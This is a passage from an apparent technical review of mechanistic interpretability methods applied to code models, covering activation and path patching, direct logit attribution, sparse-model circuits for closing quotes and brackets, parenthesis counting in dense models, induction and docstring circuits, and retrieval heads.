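Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, patched attention paths between groups of tokens in Gemma 3-12B-IT. For questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", the direct path from "not" to the last position had an effect of only 1.3%. Most of the influence went first to words such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, and then to the last position, in layers 22 to 25. Knocking out only the direct path would probably have suggested that "not" hardly matters.

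Yoon and colleagues also patched attention weights separately from value vectors. For the word "Spain", most of the effect came from how much attention the word received, and little from a change in the information it held. The same test on the `count_words` file would show whether `max` changes which tokens a head attends to or what the head copies from them.

Path patching can also test a complete hypothesis about which connections matter. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) used it in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model of ordinary text. They left the connections it names intact and replaced the induction heads' other inputs with ones computed from unrelated text. The account explained 28.2% of these heads' effect. Allowing the other first-layer heads to process the same few tokens raised this to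 48.6%. The standard account included the right heads but left out many of the connections between them.

The methods answer different questions:

| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Denoising | Is this state enough to restore the original prediction? |
| Noising | Does the prediction depend on the original version of this state? |
| Zero ablation | Does the model need anything from this component? |
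| Mean ablation | Does it need the part that varies between the reference prompts? |
| Attention knockout | Does this position have to read the span directly, in these layers? |
| Path patching | Does this component affect that one directly? |

### Direct logit attribution

With hundreds of heads to test, researchers often rank them first. Direct logit attribution does this without an intervention. It uses the fact that the final logits are a sum of contributions from all components:

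```
contribution of a head = o · [ u(target) − u(rival) ]
```

Here *o* is the head's output at the last position, rescaled as in the model's final step, and *u* is the vector the model uses to compute a token's logit. A head that adds 0.9 to the logit of ` >` and 0.2 to that of ` in` contributes 0.7 to the logit difference. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) divides each head's contribution among the tokens it attends to and adds up the shares within each span. For the example file, this would show how much of the 0.7 came from positions in the function body.

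Direct logit attribution counts only a component's direct contribution to the logits. A head that passes information from the function body to a later head can be essential and still score close to zero. A high score can also be misleading. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines a four-layer model in which later components erase what an earlier head has written, so the head's apparent contribution never reaches the logits. The paper recommends varying the prompts, especially the correct answers, and using activation patching as well.

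A high score also doesn't show that a head responds to the span. A head that promotes ` >` after any function call would score highly in both the `len` file and the `max` file, but patching it would recover nothing because its output is the same in both.

### Loop keywords in Gemma-2 2B

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation* (2026) studied how Gemma-2 2B predicts the Python keywords `break` and `continue`. Both can appear in the same places, but `break` ends a loop while `continue` skips to its next iteration, so the correct keyword depends on what the surrounding code is meant to do. The paper used direct logit attribution to choose attention heads and activation patching to test them.

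Patching the five top-ranked heads together recovered 25.4% of the gap in logit difference for `break`, averaged over 100 prompts (95% confidence interval: 15.3% to 34.1%). For `continue`, the recovery was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The logit difference moved a little, but only because the logit of the competing keyword, `break`, changed. The logit of `continue` did not change as we would expect if these heads selected the keyword.

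The study concludes that the heads are causally involved without directly determining the keyword, and that the two predictions rely on qualitatively different mechanisms. The results for `break` fit the first conclusion, but the second needs more evidence. The near-zero score for five heads shows that they don't carry the difference for `continue`, but the model could still use a similar mechanism in heads that the ranking missed. Most of the gap for `break` also remains unexplained, and it could depend on other heads, feed-forward layers, or components that compensate for one another. Because the study paired its prompts at random, the two prompts in a pair probably differed in more than one span. If so, even the 25.4% can't be attributed to a particular piece of code, such as the loop's condition.

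Heads identified by attribution are therefore candidates, and only some will pass the test. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes one that passed, in a model that places digits in a Sudoku grid. According to direct logit attribution, this head lowers the scores of digits that already appear in its part of the grid. Mean-ablating it changed the relevant logit gap by 1.43, compared with −0.17 for a control. This head changes the scores directly, which is what attribution measures, whereas choosing between `break` and `continue` may involve more intermediate steps.

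To find heads that affect the prediction through other heads, a researcher can rank them by attribution patching, which includes indirect effects, or by how much they change between the paired prompts. Yoon and colleagues ranked heads by how much their attention changed, and ranked feed-forward neurons by attribution patching. Restoring the selected components to their states from the original prompts shifted the model's preference more than restoring random ones did. Random components are a useful baseline because a 25% recovery from five selected heads would mean much more if five random heads recovered 2% than if they recovered 20%.

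### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The patch goes to the wrong position or layer | Positions before the edit don't score exactly 0, or every layer scores about 1 |
| The gap between the prompts is tiny | A few pairs score 5 or −8 and dominate the average |
| The destination is broken code | Unrelated components all score highly |
| The patch damages the model in general | Both candidates lose probability to other tokens |
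| Another component takes over | Separate ablations do little, but a joint one does a lot |
| Some components work against the answer | A patch that leaves them out scores above 1 |
| The copied state doesn't fit the rest of the run | The effect disappears with other, equally good pairs |

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a clear case of the first failure. In StableLM-2 1.6B, patching any single layer, even the earliest, gave roughly full recovery, and the recovery score on control items was 1.38. The study treats these results as evidence that the patch was invalid and doesn't interpret them. The uniform pattern is more suspicious than any single high score, because patching the edited token in the first layer should give full recovery, and a score above 1 can have a legitimate cause.

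The gap can also be too large, which happens when the destination contains broken code. Suppose random words replace the `return` line and the logit difference falls to −12. Patching in a state that only makes the text look like Python again might raise it to 0. If the source's logit difference is 3, the recovery would be 12 / 15 = 0.8, even though the model would still give ` >` and ` in` equal probability. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that when the altered input makes the model's predictions very bad, even a poor hypothesis can appear to explain nearly everything. The type of edit can also change where the effect seems to be. When Zhang and Nanda traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject's embedding produced peaks two to five times as high as replacing the subject with a similar one.

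A copied state can also be so unusual in its new surroundings that it triggers computations that never happen in normal use. To check for this, *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, measures how far each patched state lies from the average of ordinary states, relative to their normal spread. By default it flags distances above 2, and it treats a flagged patch as suspect if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference. A distance limit of 2 is too low for large vectors if the distance isn't adjusted for the number of dimensions, because an ordinary state with 1,000 dimensions would lie about 32 units from the average and the check would flag almost everything. It is better to measure the distances of unpatched states that weren't used to compute the average, and flag only patches that lie further out than nearly all of these.

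## Closing quotes and brackets opened earlier

A string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and three open brackets need three closing ones. In both cases, earlier code fully determines the target token, and the relevant span is only a few characters long. This makes closing delimiters a good first case for the methods above. The most complete explanations come from small models that OpenAI trained to be easy to interpret. The inner workings of ordinary models look much messier, although part of the difference comes from how researchers examined them.

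### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary (dense) model, every neuron can read from and write to every channel of the residual stream, where a channel is one number in the vector. A concept can therefore spread over many channels, and a channel can take part in many concepts. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of these connections during training, which left each neuron with too few to spread a concept widely. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

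Most of the models had eight layers and a context window of 256 tokens. They were trained on about 35 billion tokens of Python written by versions of GPT-4, much of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Their circuits may therefore be tidier than those of a model trained on real repositories.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Sparse models are useful to study, but Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the strongest commercial models.

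### Cutting the model down to one circuit

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two completions. The options are a closing single or double quote in one task, `]` or `]]` in another, and `in` or a colon in a third, where the correct choice depends on whether the line began with `for` or `while`.

For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The nodes of a circuit are very small: a single neuron, one channel of a query, key or value, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. The search worked as follows:

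1. Give every node an on/off switch that applies to all prompts and all token positions.
2. Mean-ablate each switched-off node, using its average over the training data.
3. Train the switches to keep the task loss low and the number of active nodes small.
4. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15.

Since the loss is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability of the correct token, a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.15), or about 86%.

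The sparse model's circuits were, on average, about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient by this test. However, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is a fairly lenient standard.

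Pruning can also find nodes that perform the same necessary computation in both paired prompts, which activation patching misses. Gao and colleagues found it easier to get good scores with patching, but the resulting circuits left out important steps.

### How a sparse model closes a string

Take these two unfinished lines:

```python
print("hello
print('hello
```

The model has to predict `")` for the first and `')` for the second. Its tokenizer treats `("` and `('` as single tokens, so the prompts differ in one token. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

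1. At the opening quote, two neurons in the earliest feed-forward layer each write a signal. One signal is positive for either type of quote and marks the place where a string opens. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A head in a much later layer uses the mark as its key and the type as its value.
3. The head's query at the end of the prompt is a positive constant, so the head attends to the position with the mark and skips the contents of the string.
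4. The head copies the type to the last position, where a positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

The attention formula becomes very simple here:

```
attention score at j = constant × mark(j)
head output          = sum over j of [ a(j) × type(j) ] ≈ type(opening quote)
```

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this to remembering which quote opened the string and repeating it at the end.

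Gao and colleagues checked that the query acts as a constant. Fixing it at one value throughout the training data increased the model's loss less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero. In ordinary code, a node that the head writes to was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. They chose this node because it was so clear, and other nodes were less clear.

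This task uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the circuit's main components to the rest of the network. The other edges presumably serve other purposes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examined single weights in one of these models without choosing a task first. For about 15% of the nonzero weights it sampled, a short rule reliably described when the weight mattered, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so these figures probably underestimate how many weights have a clear role. Still, not everything in the model is as clear as the circuit for quotes.

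### Counting brackets by averaging

In the bracket task, a flat list needs `]` and a nested one needs `]]`:

```python
[1, 2, 3
[[1, 2, 3
```

A model could keep a running count here, adding one for every opening bracket and subtracting one for every closing bracket. The sparse model takes a shortcut. Each `[` produces a positive signal. A head in layer 2 has a query close to zero and the same key everywhere, so every position gets about the same attention score. With *n* tokens in the context, each gets a weight of 1/*n*, and the head's output is an average. If *k* of the tokens are opening brackets and each has a signal of 1, then:

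```
depth signal = sum over j of [ (1/n) × open(j) ] = k / n
```

A head in layer 4 uses this depth signal as its query. Each head in this model has a built-in attention sink. When the depth signal is weak, the sink takes nearly all of the layer 4 head's attention, so the head writes almost nothing. When the signal is strong enough, attention moves to real tokens and the head promotes `]]`. Softmax makes this change fairly abrupt, so the head acts as a threshold.

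As Gao and colleagues describe it, the circuit has a detector for opening brackets and no step that subtracts closed ones. It measures how densely opening brackets occur, which is a good guide to depth only when the contexts are of similar length and contain no irrelevant brackets. The weakness is easy to see with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15:

| Text before the prediction | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Circuit predicts | Correct |
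|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | `]` | `]]` |

The averaging head includes brackets in comments, even though Python ignores them. Its depth signal also weakens in long lists, where brackets make up a smaller share of the context. Gao and colleagues found that stray brackets in a comment made the model close a flat list with `]]`, and that a long nested list made the unpruned model write a single `]`. The second error closely followed the strength of the depth signal. Because the circuit predicted these new mistakes, they are much stronger evidence for it than known answers it can reproduce.

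Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so this weakness doesn't come from sparse training. They may average brackets too, or they may fail for another reason, such as the distance to the opening bracket. Testing them with stray brackets in a short comment would help distinguish averaging from distance, because only a model that averages brackets should fail there.

The bracket circuit is messier than its simplified diagram, which has four edges. The researchers removed 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7 by hand, then rescaled two of the remaining signals to compensate. Even with very few connections, the model had some duplication, because one of the layer 3 heads performed essentially the same averaging as the head in layer 2.

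Averaging doesn't have to fail on long inputs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates small trained transformers into short programs. It includes a one-layer model trained on sequences of opening and closing symbols nested up to four deep. The resulting program combines information from all the earlier tokens in one step and then applies a function to the result, and it matches the model about 99% of the time. Every sequence starts with one marker, whose share of the tokens is 1/*n*. With *o* opening and *c* closing symbols, a network could in principle use that share to cancel out the length:

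```
( o/n − c/n ) / ( 1/n ) = o − c
```

The result is the exact depth for any length. The bracket circuit lacks both the subtraction and this correction.

### Testing the explanation in a dense model

A circuit in a specially trained model is of limited interest if ordinary models work differently, so Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge between them before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's state into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. Training rewards accurate conversion in both directions. It also rewards runs that start in one model, cross a bridge once and finish in the other with the dense model's normal predictions.

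They tested the bridges on a pair of four-layer models, one sparse and one dense. In the sparse model, one channel represented the type of quote. They gave both models a double-quoted string, calculated how that channel would change if the quote were single, and sent the change across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. They did the same with a channel that shows whether a line starts with a keyword such as `while` and so needs a colon at the end. After `return True`, the change raised the dense model's probability of a colon, though less steeply.

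This suggests that the dense model's states contain something corresponding to the sparse model's representation of quote type, and that changing it changes the dense model's prediction. It is weaker evidence that the dense model uses the same circuit, because the sparse model was trained to match the dense model's states, and changing those states can affect the prediction through a different circuit.

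### Closing parentheses in ordinary models

Rai and colleagues, whose seven models were all ordinary dense ones, used prompts of this form with different three-digit numbers:

```python
#print the string 245
print(str(str(245
```

The answer here is `)))`. All the tokenizers have a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so the task becomes a choice between four tokens. The models' accuracy was:

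| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Size alone doesn't explain these results. GPT-2 XL is the largest of the four GPT-2 models but did worst with three parentheses.

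Rai and colleagues applied direct logit attribution to the attention heads and neurons. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it favoured the right token over the other three. They called components "sound" if they were correct at least 70% of the time in more than one of the four sub-tasks, and called unreliable ones "faulty".

Sound components were rare. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, 34 reached 70% in at least one sub-task, seven in more than one, and only one, head 0 in layer 30, in all four. That head was correct nearly 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. The comparison slightly favours the head, because it only has to rank four tokens correctly, whereas the model has to rank the right token above every other token in its vocabulary. The head also depends on everything earlier layers have computed, so it is better to think of it as the place where a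 correct answer becomes available than as a small model that counts parentheses by itself.

Most components raise the scores of several closing tokens at once. For example, one CodeLlama neuron has a positive activation when four parentheses are needed, which promotes both `))))` and `)))`. When only one is needed, its activation is negative, which promotes `)`. Because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, it can't easily favour a different token in each of the four sub-tasks. Attention heads are more flexible because they can copy different information on different prompts.

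Rai and colleagues argue that the models fail when faulty components outweigh the sound ones. Suppose a sound head raises the correct token, `))))`, by 2 points relative to `)))`, while ten faulty components each raise `)))` by 0.3 points relative to `))))`. The wrong token then scores 1 point higher.

### Strengthening the reliable heads

If that account is right, strengthening the sound heads should correct the errors. Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, without changing any weights. For each model, they strengthened the same heads in all four sub-tasks. With ten heads strengthened, GPT-2 XL rose from 0% to about 100% with both three and four parentheses. With 60, every model reached about 100% in every sub-task, except GPT-2 small with four parentheses.

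The models still handled one and two parentheses almost perfectly, so the heads must have carried information about how many parentheses were needed, rather than simply making longer runs more likely. However, the test prompts used the same template as the prompts used to choose the heads and differed only in the number inside the call, so they provide little evidence about nested expressions in real code. Rai and colleagues warn that the synthetic data may exaggerate the gains.

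Strengthening 20 heads also changed scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. CodeLlama-7b went from 30.48% to 29.87%, Pythia 6.9B from 10.36% to 10.97%, and Llama 2 7B from 11.58% to 17.07%. The first two changes amount to one problem each. Llama 2 solved nine more problems, but it is unclear how much of that gain has to do with parentheses.

Some of the heads are interchangeable. In Pythia 6.9B, strengthening either of two non-overlapping groups of four heads raised accuracy with four parentheses to about 100%. But strengthening some heads that contribute to the task can lower accuracy. GPT-2 medium reached about 100% with its ten best heads strengthened, then fell to 4% when five heads that move information between earlier positions were strengthened too. Later computations use the output of those five heads, and making that output unusually large seems to disrupt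 those computations.

### When the right answer takes the lead in CodeLlama

Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, followed the prediction through the 32 layers of CodeLlama-7b. They used 168 prompts with nested calls to functions such as `str`, `list` and `set`, and applied the model's final step to the residual stream after each layer. This method, called the logit lens, shows which token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

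When the correct token was `))`, it typically entered the top ten predictions at layer 18 and first became the top prediction at layer 25, counting from zero. When three or four closing parentheses were needed, the correct token became the top prediction only in the last few layers.

The model was right on all prompts that needed two or four closing parentheses but on only 76.2% of those that needed three. Every error came from a prompt with nine to eleven opening parentheses, some of which were already closed, so the model had to account for both the opening and closing ones. Miller and colleagues suspect that this caused the errors, since none of the prompts that needed four had more than eight opening parentheses.

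Head 0 in layer 30 and a head in layer 27 had almost the same attention pattern. Both attended mainly to the innermost function call that was still open. The layer 30 head promoted the right number of closing parentheses, but the layer 27 head always promoted two, which helped when the answer was `))` and hurt otherwise. Comparing only their attention maps would not have shown this difference.

The model may work out the nesting well before the right token takes the lead, because the logit lens can miss information that isn't yet in a form the final step can use. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes to read bracket depth from fine-tuned versions of Pythia-160M on real Python functions. Their accuracy came within a point of its maximum about 55% of the way through the layers. Most tokens had shallow nesting, so the probes were already 85.9% accurate at the input, which makes the overall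 accuracy hard to interpret. The model was also much smaller than CodeLlama, and the result shows only that the depth can be decoded. Still, it is consistent with the middle layers tracking nesting and the later ones turning it into a specific token.

### Why the two pictures differ

The sparse models seem to have one short mechanism per task, while the ordinary ones have many overlapping and often unreliable contributions. Some of this difference is probably real. Sparse models have few connections, which discourages duplicate mechanisms during training. Their circuits were also 16 times smaller even when Gao and colleagues used the same pruning method on both types of model.

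The methods make the difference look larger than it is, though. Pruning looks for the smallest set of nodes that can do a task and replaces everything else with averages, so it removes much of the interference that Rai and colleagues set out to measure. They examined only direct contributions to the final scores, so their results explain how a correct signal can be outweighed there but not how the model computed it, whereas the sparse circuits trace the whole path from the opening delimiter.

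*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows that the number of parts a single dense model needs to close a bracket depends on the test. The model has 67 million parameters, and its weights were divided into thousands of small parts. With all the others switched off, 14 parts were enough to close the angle bracket after `< u , v`, which shows one way to produce the answer. But those 14 failed completely when the other parts were switched partly on or off in whatever combination did the most damage. A circuit selected to withstand that treatment had 158 parts, many of which suppress competing answers.

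This dense model also partly resembles the sparse quote circuit, which stores the presence of a quote separately from its type. When the researchers removed the relevant output of the second of the model's three main attention steps for this task, the model still predicted some kind of closing bracket but no longer identified the correct type. The probability of `>` fell from 0.547 to 0.02, while that of `)` rose from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of `]` from 0.015 to 0.075.

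There is less evidence that the models share a mechanism for counting. The sparse model's averaging head spreads its attention over the whole context, while CodeLlama's best head concentrates on one open call. CodeLlama's head should therefore be less sensitive to a long list, unless the earlier layers that direct its attention also rely on an average. Adding filler inside the parentheses, or stray brackets in the comment above them, would test this.

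## Copying names from signatures and repeated code

A model often has to copy function and variable names from earlier code because they can be almost anything, unlike closing brackets, which are a few tokens that are very common in its training data. The simplest known mechanism for this copying is the induction head, which depends on another attention head in an earlier layer.

### The induction head in two steps

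In the last line of the example file, once the programmer has typed ` count`, the next token should be `_words`, as in the signature. Two heads can find it:

1. At `_words` in the signature, a previous-token head attends to the token just before it, ` count`. It adds a record of that token to the residual stream at `_words`.
2. At the call site, where the current token is ` count`, an induction head in a later layer looks for a position whose record matches. It finds `_words` in the signature and raises the logit of that token.

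In symbols, for the current position *i* and an earlier position *j*:

```
attention from i to j:  high if token(j − 1) = token(i)
effect at i:            raises the logit of token(j)
```

The induction head must be in a later layer than the previous-token head because it uses that head's output. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) confirmed this in small transformers trained on a bare copying task. In a two-layer model, previous-token heads formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second, while one-layer models could not do the task.

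The rule works for any two tokens, so researchers can look for induction heads with meaningless text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, showed a model the same sequence of random tokens twice. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and make that token more likely. Random tokens rule out heads that merely attend to plausible next words. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that only 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed both tests, though the number depends on the thresholds chosen.

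Matching a single token is often not enough in code. Suppose the programmer adds a second loop to the example file:

```python
for line in open("drafts.txt"):
    if line not in
```

The best continuation is ` seen`, as in the first loop. But ` in` has occurred four times, followed once by ` text` (in the docstring), twice by ` open` and once by ` seen`. A head that matched only ` in` would favour ` open`. To favour ` seen`, it has to match ` not in`, which requires a record of more than one earlier token. Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models have heads that match similar contexts instead of identical tokens.

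An induction head can also copy the wrong name. After `count_words(`, it raises the probability of `text`, the parameter in the signature, although this call needs `line`. For the model to predict `line`, something else in it has to outweigh the induction head.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and had strong causal evidence about induction heads only in small models. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the mechanism in large models as more complex.

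### The docstring circuit

In 2023, the docstring researchers traced a longer chain of heads in their four-layer model, which had no feed-forward layers and had learned from ordinary text and Python. They chose the task because this model could do it while a similar three-layer model could not. The prompts looked like this one, with random words as names and descriptions:

```python
def port(self, load, size, files, last):
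    """green table

    :param load: cold river
    :param size: paper hand
    :param
```

The next token should be ` files`, and the model got such prompts right about 75% of the time. Accuracy fell to 56% when the signature had extra parameters, which meant the model could no longer find the answer by counting lines or eliminating used names. Guessing among the names would give 17%. On average, the correct name's logit was only 0.5 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong name.

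One strategy that still works on the harder prompts is to find the last name in the docstring, `size`, and predict the name that follows it in the signature, `files`. A single induction head can't do this because the current token is ` param` rather than `size`, and a comma separates the two names in the signature.

The researchers made three altered versions of each prompt and patched states from them into runs on the original, which is the noising direction:

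| Names replaced with random words | What the patches trace |
|---|---|
| `files` in the signature | The answer itself |
| `load` and `size` in the signature | How the model locates the answer |
| `load` and `size` in the docstring | How the model keeps track of the last documented name |

For each version, they first patched the residual stream to see when information moved from one position to another, and then patched single heads to find out which ones moved it. Almost all of the effect came from `size`, and `load` hardly mattered. This is the route they found, where head 1.4 means head 4 in layer 1 and both counts start at zero:

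| Head | Reads from | Writes to | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | `size` in the signature | The comma after it | The name `size` |
| 2.0 | That comma | `files` in the signature | The name `size` |
| 0.2 | The second ` param` | `size` in the docstring | The previous token was ` param` |
| 1.4 | `size` in the docstring | The last ` param` | The name `size` |
| 3.0 and 3.6 | `files` in the signature | The last ` param` | The answer |

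By the end of layer 2, the position of `files` encodes that it comes after `size`, and the position of the last ` param` encodes that `size` was the last documented name. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match these two pieces of information and copy `files`. This is the induction head's method, except that it links neighbouring parameter names instead of neighbouring tokens. Both heads attend to every name in the signature and give `files` only about twice as much attention as the others, which fits its small lead in logits.

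The evidence for head 0.2 is weaker than for the rest. None of the three alterations changes the word ` param`, so the main patches could not reveal a head that records it. The researchers found it with a quick separate test and by looking at attention maps.

Head 1.4 appears twice in the table because it behaves in two ways. At a comma, it attends to the last few tokens, and at ` param`, it acts as an induction head. The researchers checked this by placing three random words between two copies of the same token. When the token was ` param`, the head attended from the second copy to the first of the three words. When it was a comma, the head attended to the second copy itself and the tokens just before it. For most ordinary words, it attended to the first token of the prompt. Testing this head only on repeated random tokens might have missed one or both behaviors.

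Head 1.4 attended much more strongly to `size` than to `load`, which came earlier, although both follow ` param` in the docstring and a plain induction head should attend to them equally. Swapping the attention pattern of head 0.4 at the two tokens reversed this difference, while swapping the position information in their embeddings hardly changed it. Head 0.4 gives every earlier position roughly the same score, so the share of its attention that goes to the start of the prompt shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Later heads can use that share to identify the more recent name. The sparse bracket circuit relies on the same kind of averaging, but there the effect of length caused errors.

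The final test kept eight heads: the five in the table, head 0.4 and two helpers with smaller roles. With the outputs of all other heads taken from altered prompts, the model chose the right name 42% of the time. Guessing would give 17%, so the eight heads recover about 64% of the full model's gain over guessing. But some heads lower accuracy, and removing two of them (0.0 and 2.2) raised the full model's accuracy from 56% to 72%. Measured against that higher figure, the eight heads recover only about 45% of the gain. The researchers say the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance. Adding three more heads to it raised accuracy to 58%, so the rest seems to come from many small contributions.

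A circuit can also fail completely on some prompts even when its average score is good. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits, including this one, differ most from the full model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the result as poor generalisation to such inputs.

### Copying tokens and copying meaning

Induction heads copy one token at a time, but many names consist of several tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that seem to copy a whole word at once. They studied Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

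Researchers looked for token-copying heads by showing each model a random sequence twice and patching each head's output into a run where the first copy was different. A head scored highly if patching it made the next token more likely. To find concept-copying heads, they ended the sequence with a word of several tokens, patched at the position before the word, and measured the probability of its second token. A head that makes the second token more likely before the word has begun probably copies the whole word.

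The two kinds of head also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into `window`, `p` and `ane`, the token-copying heads attend to `window` and the concept-copying heads attend to `ane`, where the model has read the complete word. Mean-ablating each kind in Llama-2-7b had different effects:

| Task | Without token-copying heads | Without concept-copying heads |
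|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

A model can copy ordinary words using either token-copying heads or concept-copying heads. The roles of these heads overlapped more in Pythia-6.9b, where removing token-copying heads also hurt translation, and in OLMo-2-7b, where removing concept-copying heads also hurt the copying of random tokens.

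Feucht and colleagues then removed the top 32 token-copying heads and had the models repeat a piece of Python:

```python
foo = []
for i in range(len(bar)):
    if i % 2 == 0:
        foo.append(bar[i])
```

Llama-2-7b replaced the loop with a list comprehension, Python's one-line way of building a list:

```python
foo = [item for sublist in bar for item in sublist if i % 2 == 0]
```

This suggests a second route that carries the meaning of the code rather than its exact tokens. However, the new line isn't equivalent to the original loop, which keeps every second item of `bar`. The comprehension takes items from lists inside `bar` and tests an `i` that no longer changes. Llama-3-8b also wrote a comprehension, which was the only one of the four models' versions that Feucht and colleagues judged equivalent to the original. OLMo-2-7b repeated the loop but left out the line that creates `foo`.

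One snippet is weak evidence that models can copy code by meaning. Most of Llama-2-7b's line is a common idiom for flattening nested lists, with the original condition attached. A model that could no longer copy reliably might write something similar from common usage and the few tokens it still copied. Researchers identified the concept-copying heads in tests on English names and phrases, not on identifiers. A better test would remove token-copying heads from a code model, have it repeat many short functions, and run the results to see how often they behave like the originals.

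Later work on English text found the concept route in some models but not all. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) removed up to 100 concept-copying heads from several models and measured how well they still chose the right pronoun for a person. Accuracy fell sharply in most models, while removing the same number of random heads hardly changed it. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones, possibly because copying is spread across more heads in that model.

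The choice of names therefore matters in experiments on code. Random names such as `qmtrwa` probably force a model to rely on token copying, whereas meaningful names such as `count_words` allow both routes. A head that is essential for predicting random names could be unnecessary for predicting meaningful ones.

### Retrieval heads

An induction head finds its target through the token before it. Often the prompt contains no such match, for example when a question asks for a fact stated thousands of tokens earlier. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy in this situation. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. A head copies a token if the position with its highest attention weight lies in the needle and holds the very token that the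 model generates. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies in this way:

```
retrieval score = needle tokens the head copies / all needle tokens
```

If the needle has 10 tokens and a head copies 9 of them, its score is 0.9. Wu and colleagues used the term "retrieval heads" for heads with an average score above 0.1. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified. Masking the top 50 pushed every tested model's score on the needle test below 50%, while masking 50 random heads did much less damage. The models tended to reproduce part of the needle when only the strongest heads were masked, and they made up an answer when more were masked.

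The score covers only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that it can miss heads that retrieve information by meaning. In the example file, for instance, a head could read `len` in the function body and help predict ` >`, but its retrieval score would be zero because it never copies `len` into the output.

Wu and colleagues noticed that most retrieval heads are active only for some tokens. In a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long prompts, 12 heads were active in every test and the rest only in some. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks these changes token by token in five models, using random strings as needles. In Llama-3.1-8B, 13 heads on average copied from the needle at each step, and 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once. Fewer than half of the active heads stayed the same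 from one token to the next.

Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 best retrieval heads. The overlap score, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either, was 0.35. They conclude that a fixed list captures only a fraction of what happens, but the score makes the overlap look smaller than it is. Even if all 13 active heads were on the list, the score would be 13/20 = 0.65. A score of 0.35 means that eight or nine of the 13 were on it. With a list of 100 heads, the score fell to 0.12, close to the maximum of 0.13, so nearly all the active heads were on the longer list. These estimates are rough because they start from averages, but they suggest that the active heads change at every step, mostly within a pool of about a tenth of the model's heads.

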